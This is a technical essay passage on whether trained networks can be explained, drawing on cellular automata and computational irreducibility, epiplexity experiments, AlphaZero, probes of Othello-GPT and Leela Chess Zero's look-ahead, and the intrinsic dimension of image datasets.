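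It is still unclear whether the 432-weight network can be fully understood. ARC thinks the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, which supports the complaint about effort. But its own specialists have worked on this family of networks longer than on any other in the collection, and they would still regard an estimate that matches sampling as a major research breakthrough. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He is less confident that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which for a network means not much harder than training it, and he puts the odds of that at less than even. Training these 432 weights took little compute, but people are still looking for the explanation months after ARC published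 them.

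## Cellular automata and computational irreducibility

Nobody has yet fully explained the 432-weight network, and Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, expects that most trained networks will never be fully explained. He bases this on a general argument from the study of cellular automata, which are programs simple enough to run by hand on squared paper.

### Four steps of rule 30

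An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either black (1) or white (0). At every step all the cells change at once, and a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can form 2³ = 8 patterns, so a complete rule is a list of eight outcomes and takes 8 bits. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. The name of each rule is its list of outcomes read as a binary number, so rule 30 is 00011110:

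| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that the row starts with a single black cell. That cell is at the centre of the pattern 010, so it stays black. The cell to its left is at the centre of 001 and the cell to its right is at the centre of 100, so both turn black. All the other cells are at the centre of 000 and stay white. Applying the same table to each new row gives:

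| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

Over many more steps, the left side of the growing triangle forms regular stripes, but the rest looks random.

In Rule 15 (outcomes 00001111), by contrast, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. After 48 steps, every colour has moved 48 places to the right and flipped 48 times. An even number of flips cancels out, so the final row is the starting row shifted 48 places to the right. Anyone who notices this can work out the final row without computing the steps in between.

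Rule 30 is not expected to have such a shortcut. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting it takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". The motion of a planet on an idealised orbit is reducible, because a formula gives its position on any future date. Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common because a predictor is also a computing system. If almost all systems with complex behaviour are equally sophisticated in their computations, then no brain or machine can systematically predict what such a system will do faster than the system does it.

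This principle is a hypothesis, and irreducibility is hard to prove in particular cases. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110. With the right starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a general shortcut for it would be a shortcut for every program.

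### Wolfram's argument about trained networks

Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024) applied this idea to neural networks. Ordinary networks are hard to picture, so he looked for the simplest systems that can still learn and drew everything that happens inside them.

The simplest of these was a cellular automaton with three colours, whose rule has 27 outcomes. The goal was a rule whose pattern, starting from one coloured cell, dies out after exactly 40 steps. The program changed one outcome at random and undid the change if it took the pattern's lifetime further from 40. Repeating this produced a rule that met the goal, and different runs found rules that behaved quite differently.

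Wolfram then built "rule arrays", which resemble a network more closely. A rule array is a grid in which each position, at each step, has its own choice between two rules. These choices correspond to weights. With rules 4 and 146 as the options, random changes easily produced arrays whose patterns lasted exactly 50 steps. He also trained arrays to compute a numerical function, with the input encoded as the position of a single black cell in the top row and the answer as the position of a black cell in the bottom row. After 50,000 attempted changes, one array computed the function almost correctly.

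Most of the successful arrays looked disordered. Wolfram could write a simple solution to the 50-step task by hand, with one instance of the second rule in the right place, but random changes usually produced arrays whose complicated behaviour happened to last 50 steps instead.

Wolfram argues from these results that a trained network is typically an irreducible process that "happens to work". He reasons that simple programs produce an enormous variety of complex behaviour, much of it irreducible, and that training searches through this variety and keeps whatever meets the goal, without favouring solutions that people can follow. In his view, researchers can trace a network's steps but should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of why those steps give the right answer. He compares training to building a wall from stones found lying around, where the only explanation of the pattern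 is that those were the stones available. He also thinks that forcing training to produce understandable solutions would remove most of its power, because it would rule out irreducible processes.

Wolfram says that every irreducible system still contains "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects of its behaviour that are easy to predict, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas. In machine learning, the smooth decline of the loss in large training runs may be such a pocket. But he doubts that the pockets in a network coincide with what people want to know about it. A network might have a collective rhythm, like the electrical waves doctors record from a brain, that reveals little about how it processes information.

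### How far the evidence goes

The experiments show convincingly that a crude search can find solutions that nobody would design, but not that these solutions are irreducible. Wolfram judges irreducibility mostly from how the diagrams look, which can be misleading. The weights of the multiplication networks also looked like a dense mixture until researchers put the numbers in the right order.

The disorder comes partly from the search method. In one variation, Wolfram's program tested every possible single change and made the best one. Starting from a uniform array, this method solved the lifetime task in a way he describes as very "mechanical". It got stuck on the numerical function, so it is not a general remedy. The network that learned modular addition by rotating points on a circle also shows the effect of the search, since its training favoured small weights.

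Irreducibility is also difficult to apply to a network, because it concerns what happens as a process runs without end, while a network produces each output in a fixed number of steps. If the range of inputs is small enough, looking up the answer in a table is always faster than computing it. The concept applies better to a language model that writes a long text, because each word becomes input to the next step and the process can continue indefinitely.

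One of Wolfram's examples in fact shows that a system can be unreadable without being irreducible. He looked for the smallest arrays of AND and XOR operations that compute a single step of a rule such as rule 30. (XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) These arrays are tiny, and even the most difficult of the functions he tried seem to need only 15 elements. Yet Wolfram could not see from the smallest arrays for rule 30 what they compute. He then built a larger array from the formula

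new cell = x XOR y XOR z XOR (y AND z)

where x, y and z are the left, centre and right cells, and could follow it easily with the formula as a guide. The function has only eight possible inputs, so there is no long computation to shorten. The smallest arrays are hard to read for some other reason, probably that each element serves several purposes at once. This is awkward for Lillicrap and Kording's premise that understanding requires compactness, since here the longer description is the one people understand.

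Some writers on AI safety have used irreducibility to argue against studying the internals of networks in detail. They compare an advanced AI acting in the world to an ecosystem, whose future nobody can compute without letting it unfold. They argue that the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do is to run it in the same environment, and that mapping its internal circuits would not make prediction faster. In their view, only coarse models, such as those from game theory, could give robust predictions, and those would be limited in scope.

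The conclusion is plausible for exact predictions of a long series of actions. It is much weaker for the questions safety researchers usually ask, such as whether a model contains a hidden trigger or represents a statement as false. Answering those does not require simulating the model's whole future. The comparison with ecosystems is only an analogy, and nobody has derived the irreducibility of an AI system from anything known about its weights.

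### A short description that takes a long time to run

Even if Wolfram is right that most trained networks are irreducible, they could still be compressible. For example, running rule 30 on a row of 64 cells for a million steps produces 64 million cells. Describing all of them takes only 8 bits for the rule, 64 bits for the starting row, 20 bits for the number of steps and a short program that applies the rule. The computation may be irreducible, but its output has very low Kolmogorov complexity.

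Wolfram notes in *A New Kind of Science* that anything produced by a short rule has a correspondingly short description. He suspects that the rules behind most complex behaviour are extremely simple, and that the difficulty lies in working out their consequences. In *History of computational irreducibility*, a note to the same book, he calls the incompressibility studied in information theory "rather different" from irreducibility. Irreducibility concerns running time, so it cannot support the claim that a complicated world makes a network's shortest description long.

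The two properties do meet when a predictor has a deadline. A longer rule table can save steps. To find the colours of N neighbouring cells N steps ahead, it is enough to know 3N cells of the present row, because influence travels at most one cell per step. A table could therefore list the outcome for every pattern of 3N cells and jump N steps at a time. The entries below follow from counting the patterns:

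| Steps per jump | Length of the table | Jumps needed for 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 bits | 64 |
| 2 | 128 bits | 32 |
| 4 | 16,384 bits | 16 |
| 8 | about 134 million bits | 8 |

All four tables describe the same automaton. The rule could regenerate the longest table, but only by doing much of the work that the table is meant to save. Someone who has time for only eight jumps, and not for regenerating the table, needs to store 134 million bits instead of 8. People used to print tables of logarithms for the same reason, although the method for calculating a logarithm fits on a page.

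These tables are the crudest way to save time by making a predictor longer, because they list every pattern separately. A much shorter set of rules may cover most cases if the automaton's behaviour has some regularity. Without any regularity, a predictor with too little time can only guess.

### Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues tested this by training transformers of many sizes on three automata that differ only in their 8-bit rule. They first ran each automaton for 1,000 steps from a random row of 64 cells to get past its atypical early behaviour. Each transformer received the current row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They then estimated the epiplexity (the length of the best model under a time limit) and how much of the data still looked random.

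| Rule | Behaviour | Part that still looks random | Length of the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repetitive | Small | Short |
| 30 | Random-looking | As large as possible | Close to zero |
| 54 | A mixture of order and disorder | Medium | Long |

The networks quickly learned rule 15, as expected given its shortcut. They made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving slowly on rule 54 with more computation. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and interact when they meet, and a network can learn a lot about these patterns without being able to predict every cell.

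Rule 30 is the standard example of irreducible behaviour, yet it leaves a network with as little to learn as coin tosses do, contrary to what pessimists might expect. The automaton that does force a long model is partly predictable.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram reports a similar experiment on a single automaton whose behaviour mixes simple and complex regions. A network with about 800,000 weights trained on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, to continue a pattern from its first half. It got the simple regions right but was usually only vaguely right about the complex ones, and more training seemed unlikely to help much.

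A program could predict the rule 30 rows in these experiments perfectly, well within the time that the networks used. Running rule 30 for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, far fewer operations than even the smallest of Finzi and colleagues' networks needs for one prediction. The strict definition of epiplexity allows any program, so by that definition the rows would not look random. Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks, because searching through all programs is not feasible, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to carry out a long chain of steps. The results therefore measure what this kind of learner can extract from the data. That is probably the more relevant quantity for explaining why trained networks are as complicated as they are, but it means that some of the complexity comes from the learner.

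### Inferring what the data leave out

A transformer can learn to predict Rule 30 when the number of steps is small. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran the rule for only four steps on 32 cells, and the network learned to predict the result perfectly. They then hid the first one to five cells of the starting row.

With h cells hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows, and no predictor can achieve an expected loss below h bits per example. The networks reached this limit each time, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. This growth would be expected if a network ran every possible starting row forward and discarded those that conflicted with the output cells it had already seen, but Finzi and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals to check. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h.

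A very short program produced these data by applying rule 30 four times and deleting some cells. The program doesn't need to infer the deleted cells, but the network does. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, an example they take from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues. A reader who wants to predict the murderer before the detective reveals the name has to infer who it is from the clues, which may be harder than the author's task.

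They found the same effect in a task where the reasoning is easy. Each example was a sequence of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, and a randomly generated table gave the probability of each symbol given the one before it. The networks received this table with the entries for none, some or all of the symbols missing. When only some were missing, the best strategy was to use the remaining entries and estimate the others from the sequence so far. The networks did both, although the program that generated the sequences contains no method for estimating probabilities. Their estimated epiplexity was higher in this case than when the whole table was present or missing.

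Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best model can be than the program that generated the data, even if the model has more time than that program. They have not proved this, but they do prove that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as nearly all cryptographers assume, then some data sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. The logarithm grows very slowly, and is only about 30 for a billion bits of data.

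### When more computation gives a shorter model

In the last of their automaton experiments, a short model replaced a long one. The task was to predict the row that rule 54 produces after 64 steps. Some networks had to produce this row directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows, much as a language model can write out its reasoning before an answer. The version that worked best wrote 16 rows, so each prediction had to cover only four steps.

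With little computation, the direct networks did better. With more, they improved and their estimated epiplexity rose, probably because they were learning more kinds of travelling pattern and more about what happens when two of them collide. At a certain compute budget, the step-by-step networks overtook them, and the total code length and epiplexity both dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the step-by-step networks having learned the rule itself and applied it repeatedly. Networks that wrote 2, 4 or 8 rows showed no such advantage, presumably because each jump was still too long.

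This is the clearest evidence in the debate that a network can learn a long model from data generated by a short process. The data were the same throughout, and an 8-bit rule and a starting row determined every cell. The complicated model was the best a network could learn when it could not carry out all the steps, and networks that could carry them out did not need it.

The same result is unlikely for networks trained on natural data. Finzi and colleagues call this case uncommon because the step-by-step solution was attainable. For natural data and realistic compute budgets, they expect more computation to reveal more structure and therefore lengthen the best model. Even if a few short laws govern the world, a language model will not be able to predict the next word of a newspaper by simulating atoms, so it has to store the consequences of those laws instead.

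### Coarse questions about irreducible systems

People rarely need to predict every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an automaton that is hard to predict in detail might be easy to predict in outline. Their method groups the cells into blocks of N and replaces each block with a single summary cell. The summary works if it obeys a rule of its own:

summary of (detailed row after N steps) = coarse rule applied once to (summary of the detailed row)

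This must hold exactly for every possible starting row. If it does, anyone who only wants the summary can ignore the detailed row and run the coarse rule, which uses fewer cells and fewer steps.

Rule 146 gives an example that can be checked by hand. It looks random, and it turns a cell black only for the patterns 111, 100 and 001. Suppose its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only if all three cells are black. In rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier. By the same reasoning, those five come from seven, and the seven from nine. So a block is black after three steps only if that block and both of its neighbours were black at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, one of the simplest automata, in which every black stretch loses one cell at each end per step, so a formula gives its length at any time.

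Israeli and Goldenfeld searched all 256 rules for summaries of this kind and found one for 240 of them, including some random-looking rules. The 16 failures are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images or colour-swapped versions. The transformers also failed on rule 30. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, suggests that limited computing power explains the search's failures. It argues that the probability of finding a summary approaches 1 as the blocks get larger, because the large-scale rules of automata tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity.

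The finding shows that an irreducible system can still be predictable in some respects, but how much this helps depends on the summary. For rule 110, the one with a proof of irreducibility, the predictable summary contains almost no information about what the rule does. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row, but rule 110 never produces it. If a block of five cells counts as black only when it contains this pattern, the coarse picture is always white after the first step. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found summaries of rule 110 that merge more than a quarter of the possible 12-cell blocks with others, but these keep all of its long-run behaviour and so remain just as hard to predict.

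Rule 146 is a better case, though nobody has proved that it is irreducible. Even there, the predictable behavior soon ends, because every finite black stretch in the summary eventually disappears. The detailed pattern continues after the summary goes blank.

A summary can also be exactly what someone wants. Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the space ahead is free. Counting the cars in each block of two cells gives a coarse three-state automaton that correctly shows where the traffic jams are without tracking each car. Wolfram's "pockets" allow for all of these cases. He reasonably doubts whether the pockets are useful, but that has to be settled for each system, and the general theory of irreducibility does not predict the answer for a neural network.

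### Chaos and the weather

People can predict the weather only in part. The usual explanation is chaos, which means that small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Chaos is different from computational irreducibility, and Wolfram points out that a chaotic system can even have a formula for its later states. For example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part and repeat. The result after t steps is the fractional part of 2^t times the starting number, which can be calculated without the intermediate steps. But each step removes the first remaining binary digit of the starting number, so someone who knows only the first ten digits knows nothing about the result after ten steps, however fast their computer is.

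Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz system, three equations that Edward Lorenz derived as a simplified model of air heated from below. A small error in the system's state grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each period of roughly 1.1 time units, so ten bits of precision are lost after about seven periods. The model had to predict the state after 30 periods, and giving it the starting state did not improve its predictions. It did learn how often the system visits each region of its space of possible states. Similarly, a forecaster can't predict the temperature in Paris on a given day next July but can say that it will probably be warm.

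Learned weather models are faster than step-by-step physical simulation at forecasting a few days ahead, when the starting state still matters. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into cells and applies the equations of physics every few minutes of simulated time, which takes a supercomputer. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of past weather. It advances the forecast six hours at a time and produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own learned model alongside its physical one since February 2025.

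GraphCast has about 37 million weights, while the equations of air flow fit on a page. Some of those weights presumably hold facts about the Earth's surface that the equations don't contain, but part of the extra length probably saves time, as the longer tables for jumping several steps of an automaton do. A model trained to minimise its average error produces smoother maps the further ahead it forecasts, because it averages over storms whose positions it can no longer determine. Newer learned models instead generate many possible forecasts, so that forecasters can see how quickly the forecasts diverge.

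## Board games with short rules and large learned models

The rules of chess fit on a page, yet networks that play it well have tens or hundreds of millions of weights. A chess network that learns only by playing against itself has no facts about the natural world to store, such as the mountains and coastlines in a weather model.

Strictly speaking, chess is a formal task, because a short rule called minimax determines the correct moves in every position. The rule is to follow every legal move and reply to the end of the game, then choose a move that guarantees the best result against perfect play. A short program can do this, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so nobody can use it to play chess. People and networks rely instead on a large body of knowledge about openings, piece values and tactics. Nobody knows a short list of rules that could replace it,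 so in practice learning chess resembles learning from natural data.

### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It started with the rules and random weights, and used no human games. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with a prediction of the result.
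2. A search program uses these outputs to decide which continuations to explore, and returns most often to the promising ones.
3. The program plays whole games against itself, choosing each move by this search.
4. Training shifts the weights so that the move probabilities match how often the search visited each move, and the predictions match the actual results.

Each round of training therefore stores some of what the search worked out, and the next search starts from a better network.

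Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in AlphaZero's weights comes from. The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, but the finished network has tens of millions of weights and holds megabytes of information about the game. This seems to conflict with classical information theory, because the training program, the data and the random numbers together limit the Kolmogorov complexity of any network's weights. Here the program generates the data itself, and a pseudorandom generator can produce the random numbers from a short seed, so AlphaZero's weights are hardly more complex, in this sense, than its source code.

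This limit does not account for running time. Someone with only the source code needs thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips to get a strong move, while someone with the weights gets one immediately, so for a player with limited time, the computation has created information.

AlphaZero is a clear counterexample to one step in the balloon argument. Lillicrap and Kording hold that most of the information in a working model comes from a complicated world, but AlphaZero learned games whose rules fit on a page. A large, useful network is therefore not, by itself, evidence of complicated data. The example does not weaken their pessimism about interpreting the network, because the source code shows how the weights were produced but does not show why the network ranks one move above another.

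### The same games in two orders

Finzi and colleagues also showed that the amount a network learns from chess games depends on how the games are written down. They took games from Lichess, a free chess website, and wrote each one once with the moves before the final board and once with the final board first. They trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million weights on each version.

For a predictor with unlimited computing power, the order makes no difference:

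bits for the moves + bits for the board, given the moves = bits for the board + bits for the moves, given the board

When the moves come before the board, encoding the board takes almost no extra bits, because a simple procedure can replay the game to produce it. If the order is reversed, the network has to predict the position without the moves, then infer which moves could have led to it. A perfect predictor would make up for the extra bits used on the board by predicting the moves better.

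The networks could not fully do this. At small compute budgets, the two orders gave the same results, probably because the networks learned only surface statistics that both versions share. At larger budgets, the board-first networks predicted the games less well (higher loss) but learned more structure (higher epiplexity).

To test whether the extra structure was useful, Finzi and colleagues fine-tuned networks with 10 million weights on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. On difficult chess puzzles, the two orders led to about the same accuracy. The board-first network was significantly more accurate on the other task, which was to sort positions into nine classes, from a disadvantage of at least eight pawns to an advantage of at least eight.

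They attribute this to a richer internal representation of the board, which is plausible, but the format of the tasks could also explain it. The evaluation examples began with a board, and the network trained on board-first games had already been trained to use a board at the start of a text. The puzzles were sequences of moves, which suited the other network. The experiment provides stronger evidence that order changes how much a network learns than it does about what the network learned.

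These games were also played by humans, so some of the structure reflects the habits of human players. In a comparison of datasets at equal compute, the chess games had less epiplexity than web text but more than small photographs of animals and vehicles. A network therefore had more to learn from the chess games than from the photographs, even though the rules of chess fit on a page.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

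Researchers have studied how game-playing networks represent this knowledge internally. Much of the work concerns Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights. Its input is a list of moves, such as C4 or E3, with no picture of the board. The best-known version trained on random legal games, so it learned which moves are legal but not which are good. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), its top choice is legal in 99.94% of positions. A page of code that lists the legal moves predicts its output almost perfectly, so its input-output behavior has a short description.

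Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. The probes could recover whether each square was black, white or empty, but only if they were themselves small neural networks. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum, were wrong more than 20% of the time. When Li and colleagues edited the internal numbers to change the represented board, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

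Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then found a simpler description in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the labels switch with every turn. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes were right more than 99% of the time from the fourth layer on. As with multiplication modulo a prime, the structure had looked complicated because researchers had used the wrong labels.

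A probe can also succeed even if the network doesn't represent the board. A disc placed one move ago is probably still the colour of the player who placed it, so a list of who played where already gives many right answers. *How High Is 0.6?* compares the probes with such summaries, including the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. In this comparison, the relative labels give the clearest evidence that the network represents the board.

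The finding also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found similar board representations in all of them. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games at once. When the second game had different rules for capturing discs, directions found with a probe for one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as well as directions found for that game. When the second game was ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares, a single rotation of the network's internal numbers turned one game's representation into the other's.

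This part of the network has a short, readable description made up of 192 directions, each with a plain label, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. But the description covers only an intermediate result, not how the network computes it. It may also overstate how much of the board the network represents. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a network trained on Othello moves, then trained further to output the true board, often recovered only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. The network confused boards that allow the same moves.

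### Many local rules

A programmer would compute the board by replaying the game and flipping the trapped discs after each move. A transformer with eight layers can't do this for a game of up to 60 moves. Finding which discs move 30 traps requires the board after move 29, but that board is complete only in the later layers, which the early layers at move 30 can't access. The network therefore has to estimate the board from the whole list of moves in a few parallel steps.

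It appears to do so with many local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount an earlier example in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. If A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This neuron doesn't cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also responds wrongly when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the result.

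Neurons in later layers use the board to find legal moves, and many of them detect particular lines of discs. One sentence of the rules generates all 1,036 lines that can make a move legal. Training produced separate detectors for separate squares and directions rather than anything equivalent to that sentence.

Singh and colleagues tried to write these detectors down automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron responds from the answers to up to four successive yes-or-no questions, such as whether C3 is empty. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they replaced such neurons with the corresponding trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately.

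The trees are much shorter than the weights they stand for. Each tree has at most 15 questions, chosen from 320 possibilities, and at most 16 answers. At one byte per answer, a tree takes at most about 250 bits, whereas the neuron's 512 input weights take about 16,000 bits at ordinary precision. The saving is partial because the trees take the board as given, fit imperfectly and cover fewer than half the neurons in that layer.

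Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons whose trees matched a particular line. Away from the centre of the board, the predicted probability of a move fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points when that line made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when another line did. The probability fell almost to zero in only about 8% of the cases where that line made the move legal, so other parts of the network must support the same prediction. Researchers' long list of partial rules for Othello-GPT is still incomplete.

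The rules a network learns can be closer to those in the rulebook. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer trained on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. The network represents the board by rows, columns and boxes instead of single cells, and localised parts of it check the constraints on them. Sudoku has only 27 rows, columns and boxes in total, so a list of the parts that check them can be fairly short.

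### Look-ahead in a chess network

Othello-GPT only needs to find legal moves, but a chess player needs to find good ones, which often means working out what will happen several moves later. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this ability in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method. They studied its network without the search program. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and although it chooses each move in a single pass, it still has a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

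In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice before any piece has moved there. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could test this by replacing the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position. Across 22,500 puzzles, doing this to the destination of the player's second move reduced the chance of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The effect was far smaller for most other squares.

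They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, substantially impaired the network on more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the destination of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights.

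There is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, but Jenner and colleagues say they do not understand the exact algorithm well. They could label 78 of the network's 360 attention heads, which move information between squares, as following the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that look-ahead can extend to seven moves, counting both sides, and cover several alternative lines, but varies a great deal with the position. This variation makes a single short account of the algorithm less likely.

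Even a complete account of look-ahead would not predict the network's moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out a preferred move after every layer of the same network. They found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead were still present, but late layers had shifted the choice towards safer moves, often away from a sacrifice. When they pushed the network's internal numbers in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Part of the shift towards safer moves therefore has a simple description, though the same push made the network fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

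They also held a tournament among the layers:

| Layers used | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| First 6 | 993 |
| First 12 | 1,117 |
| First 14 | 1,670 |
| All 15 | 2,268 |

A gap of 600 points means that the stronger side scores about 97%, so removing one layer makes the player far weaker. But a network trained with 14 layers would surely do much better than the first 14 layers of this one, which were never trained to choose a move on their own. The result therefore doesn't establish the pessimists' claim that any shortened description loses most of the skill. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) also links skill to depth, in a network that imitates human players of different strengths. Raising the network's skill setting, with every weight fixed, shifts computation towards deeper layers.

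### Whether the networks are just wasteful

These networks may be large because training is inefficient rather than because of anything about the games, and for Othello-GPT this is largely true. It uses 25 million weights for a task that a page of code performs without error, and Singh and colleagues cite work that found the board representation even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Some of the waste comes from the architecture, which cannot replay the game move by move.

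For chess, the best test would shrink a strong network while keeping its playing strength constant. The nearest evidence compares networks built by different groups. Jenner and colleagues note that their network, with 109 million weights, is at least as strong as the 270-million-weight network that DeepMind researchers trained in 2024 to play without search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network with 79 million weights that correctly predicts 57.1% of human players' moves. The previous best was 55.9%, from a network with 355 million weights and a search program. Predicting human moves measures imitation, so this result is only weak evidence about playing strength.

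These comparisons show that more than half of a network's weights, and perhaps more than three quarters, can be unnecessary. The smaller networks still have tens of millions of weights, far more than anyone could read. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by encoding the training process rather than counting stored weights. A much smaller player of the same strength may exist, but it could be as unreadable as the compressed image networks.

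Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with no neural network, is the better evidence that strong chess has a readable description. It was far stronger than any human, and people wrote all of it. Its programmers assigned scores to features such as king safety and threats, and a search applied these scores to millions of positions a second. The program is much shorter than Leela's weights, and programmers can read it piece by piece. Its evaluation of positions is cruder than Leela's, but it makes up for this with far more computation per move. Sandmann and colleagues found that search also makes up for errors in Leela's network, since the full engine, with enough search, solves the puzzles that the network gets wrong.

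Stockfish shows that a program people can understand can play superhuman chess, though it does not explain what Leela's network computes. Go supports Lillicrap and Kording's argument better. Programmers never managed to write a comparable scoring function for Go positions, and before neural networks the best Go programs played only at the level of strong amateurs.

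## Natural images and low-dimensional structure

Lillicrap and Kording built their argument around networks that recognise objects in photographs. Photographs also provide the most measurements in support of the reply that natural data has low-dimensional structure. A colour photograph at the size commonly used for ImageNet has 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, or 150,528 numbers in total. Picking those numbers at random produces static, and will practically never produce a face or a tree. Real photographs therefore fill only a minute part of the space of possible pictures. If that part has a simple shape, a network may need far less information than the number of pixels suggests.

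### Counting the directions in which photographs vary

According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. The Earth's surface, for example, sits in three-dimensional space, but latitude and longitude specify any place on it. Turning a mug, dimming the lamp or moving the camera closer would each produce a continuous series of slightly different photographs of the mug. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent changes of this kind.

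Nobody can list these changes for a large collection of photographs, so researchers estimate their number from the distances between images. If points lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies the number of points inside it by 2². In d dimensions the factor is 2^d, so most of a point's neighbours lie at nearly the same distance when d is large. The second-nearest neighbour is typically about 65% further away than the nearest on a sheet, but only about 2.5% further in 40 dimensions.

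Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used an estimator based on this effect. Let T_j(x) be the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate at x from k neighbours is

d(x) = 1 / [ average of ln(T_k(x) / T_j(x)) over j = 1, …, k−1 ]

They averaged 1/d(x) over all images and inverted the result. Their estimates for four standard image sets, with k between 3 and 20, were:

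| Image set | Contents | Numbers per image | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 3,072 | 9 to 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

To check the method, Pope and colleagues needed realistic images of known dimension. They took a network that turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture, fixed all but ten of the numbers, and generated pictures of basenji dogs. These pictures can vary in at most ten independent ways, and the method's estimates were close to ten.

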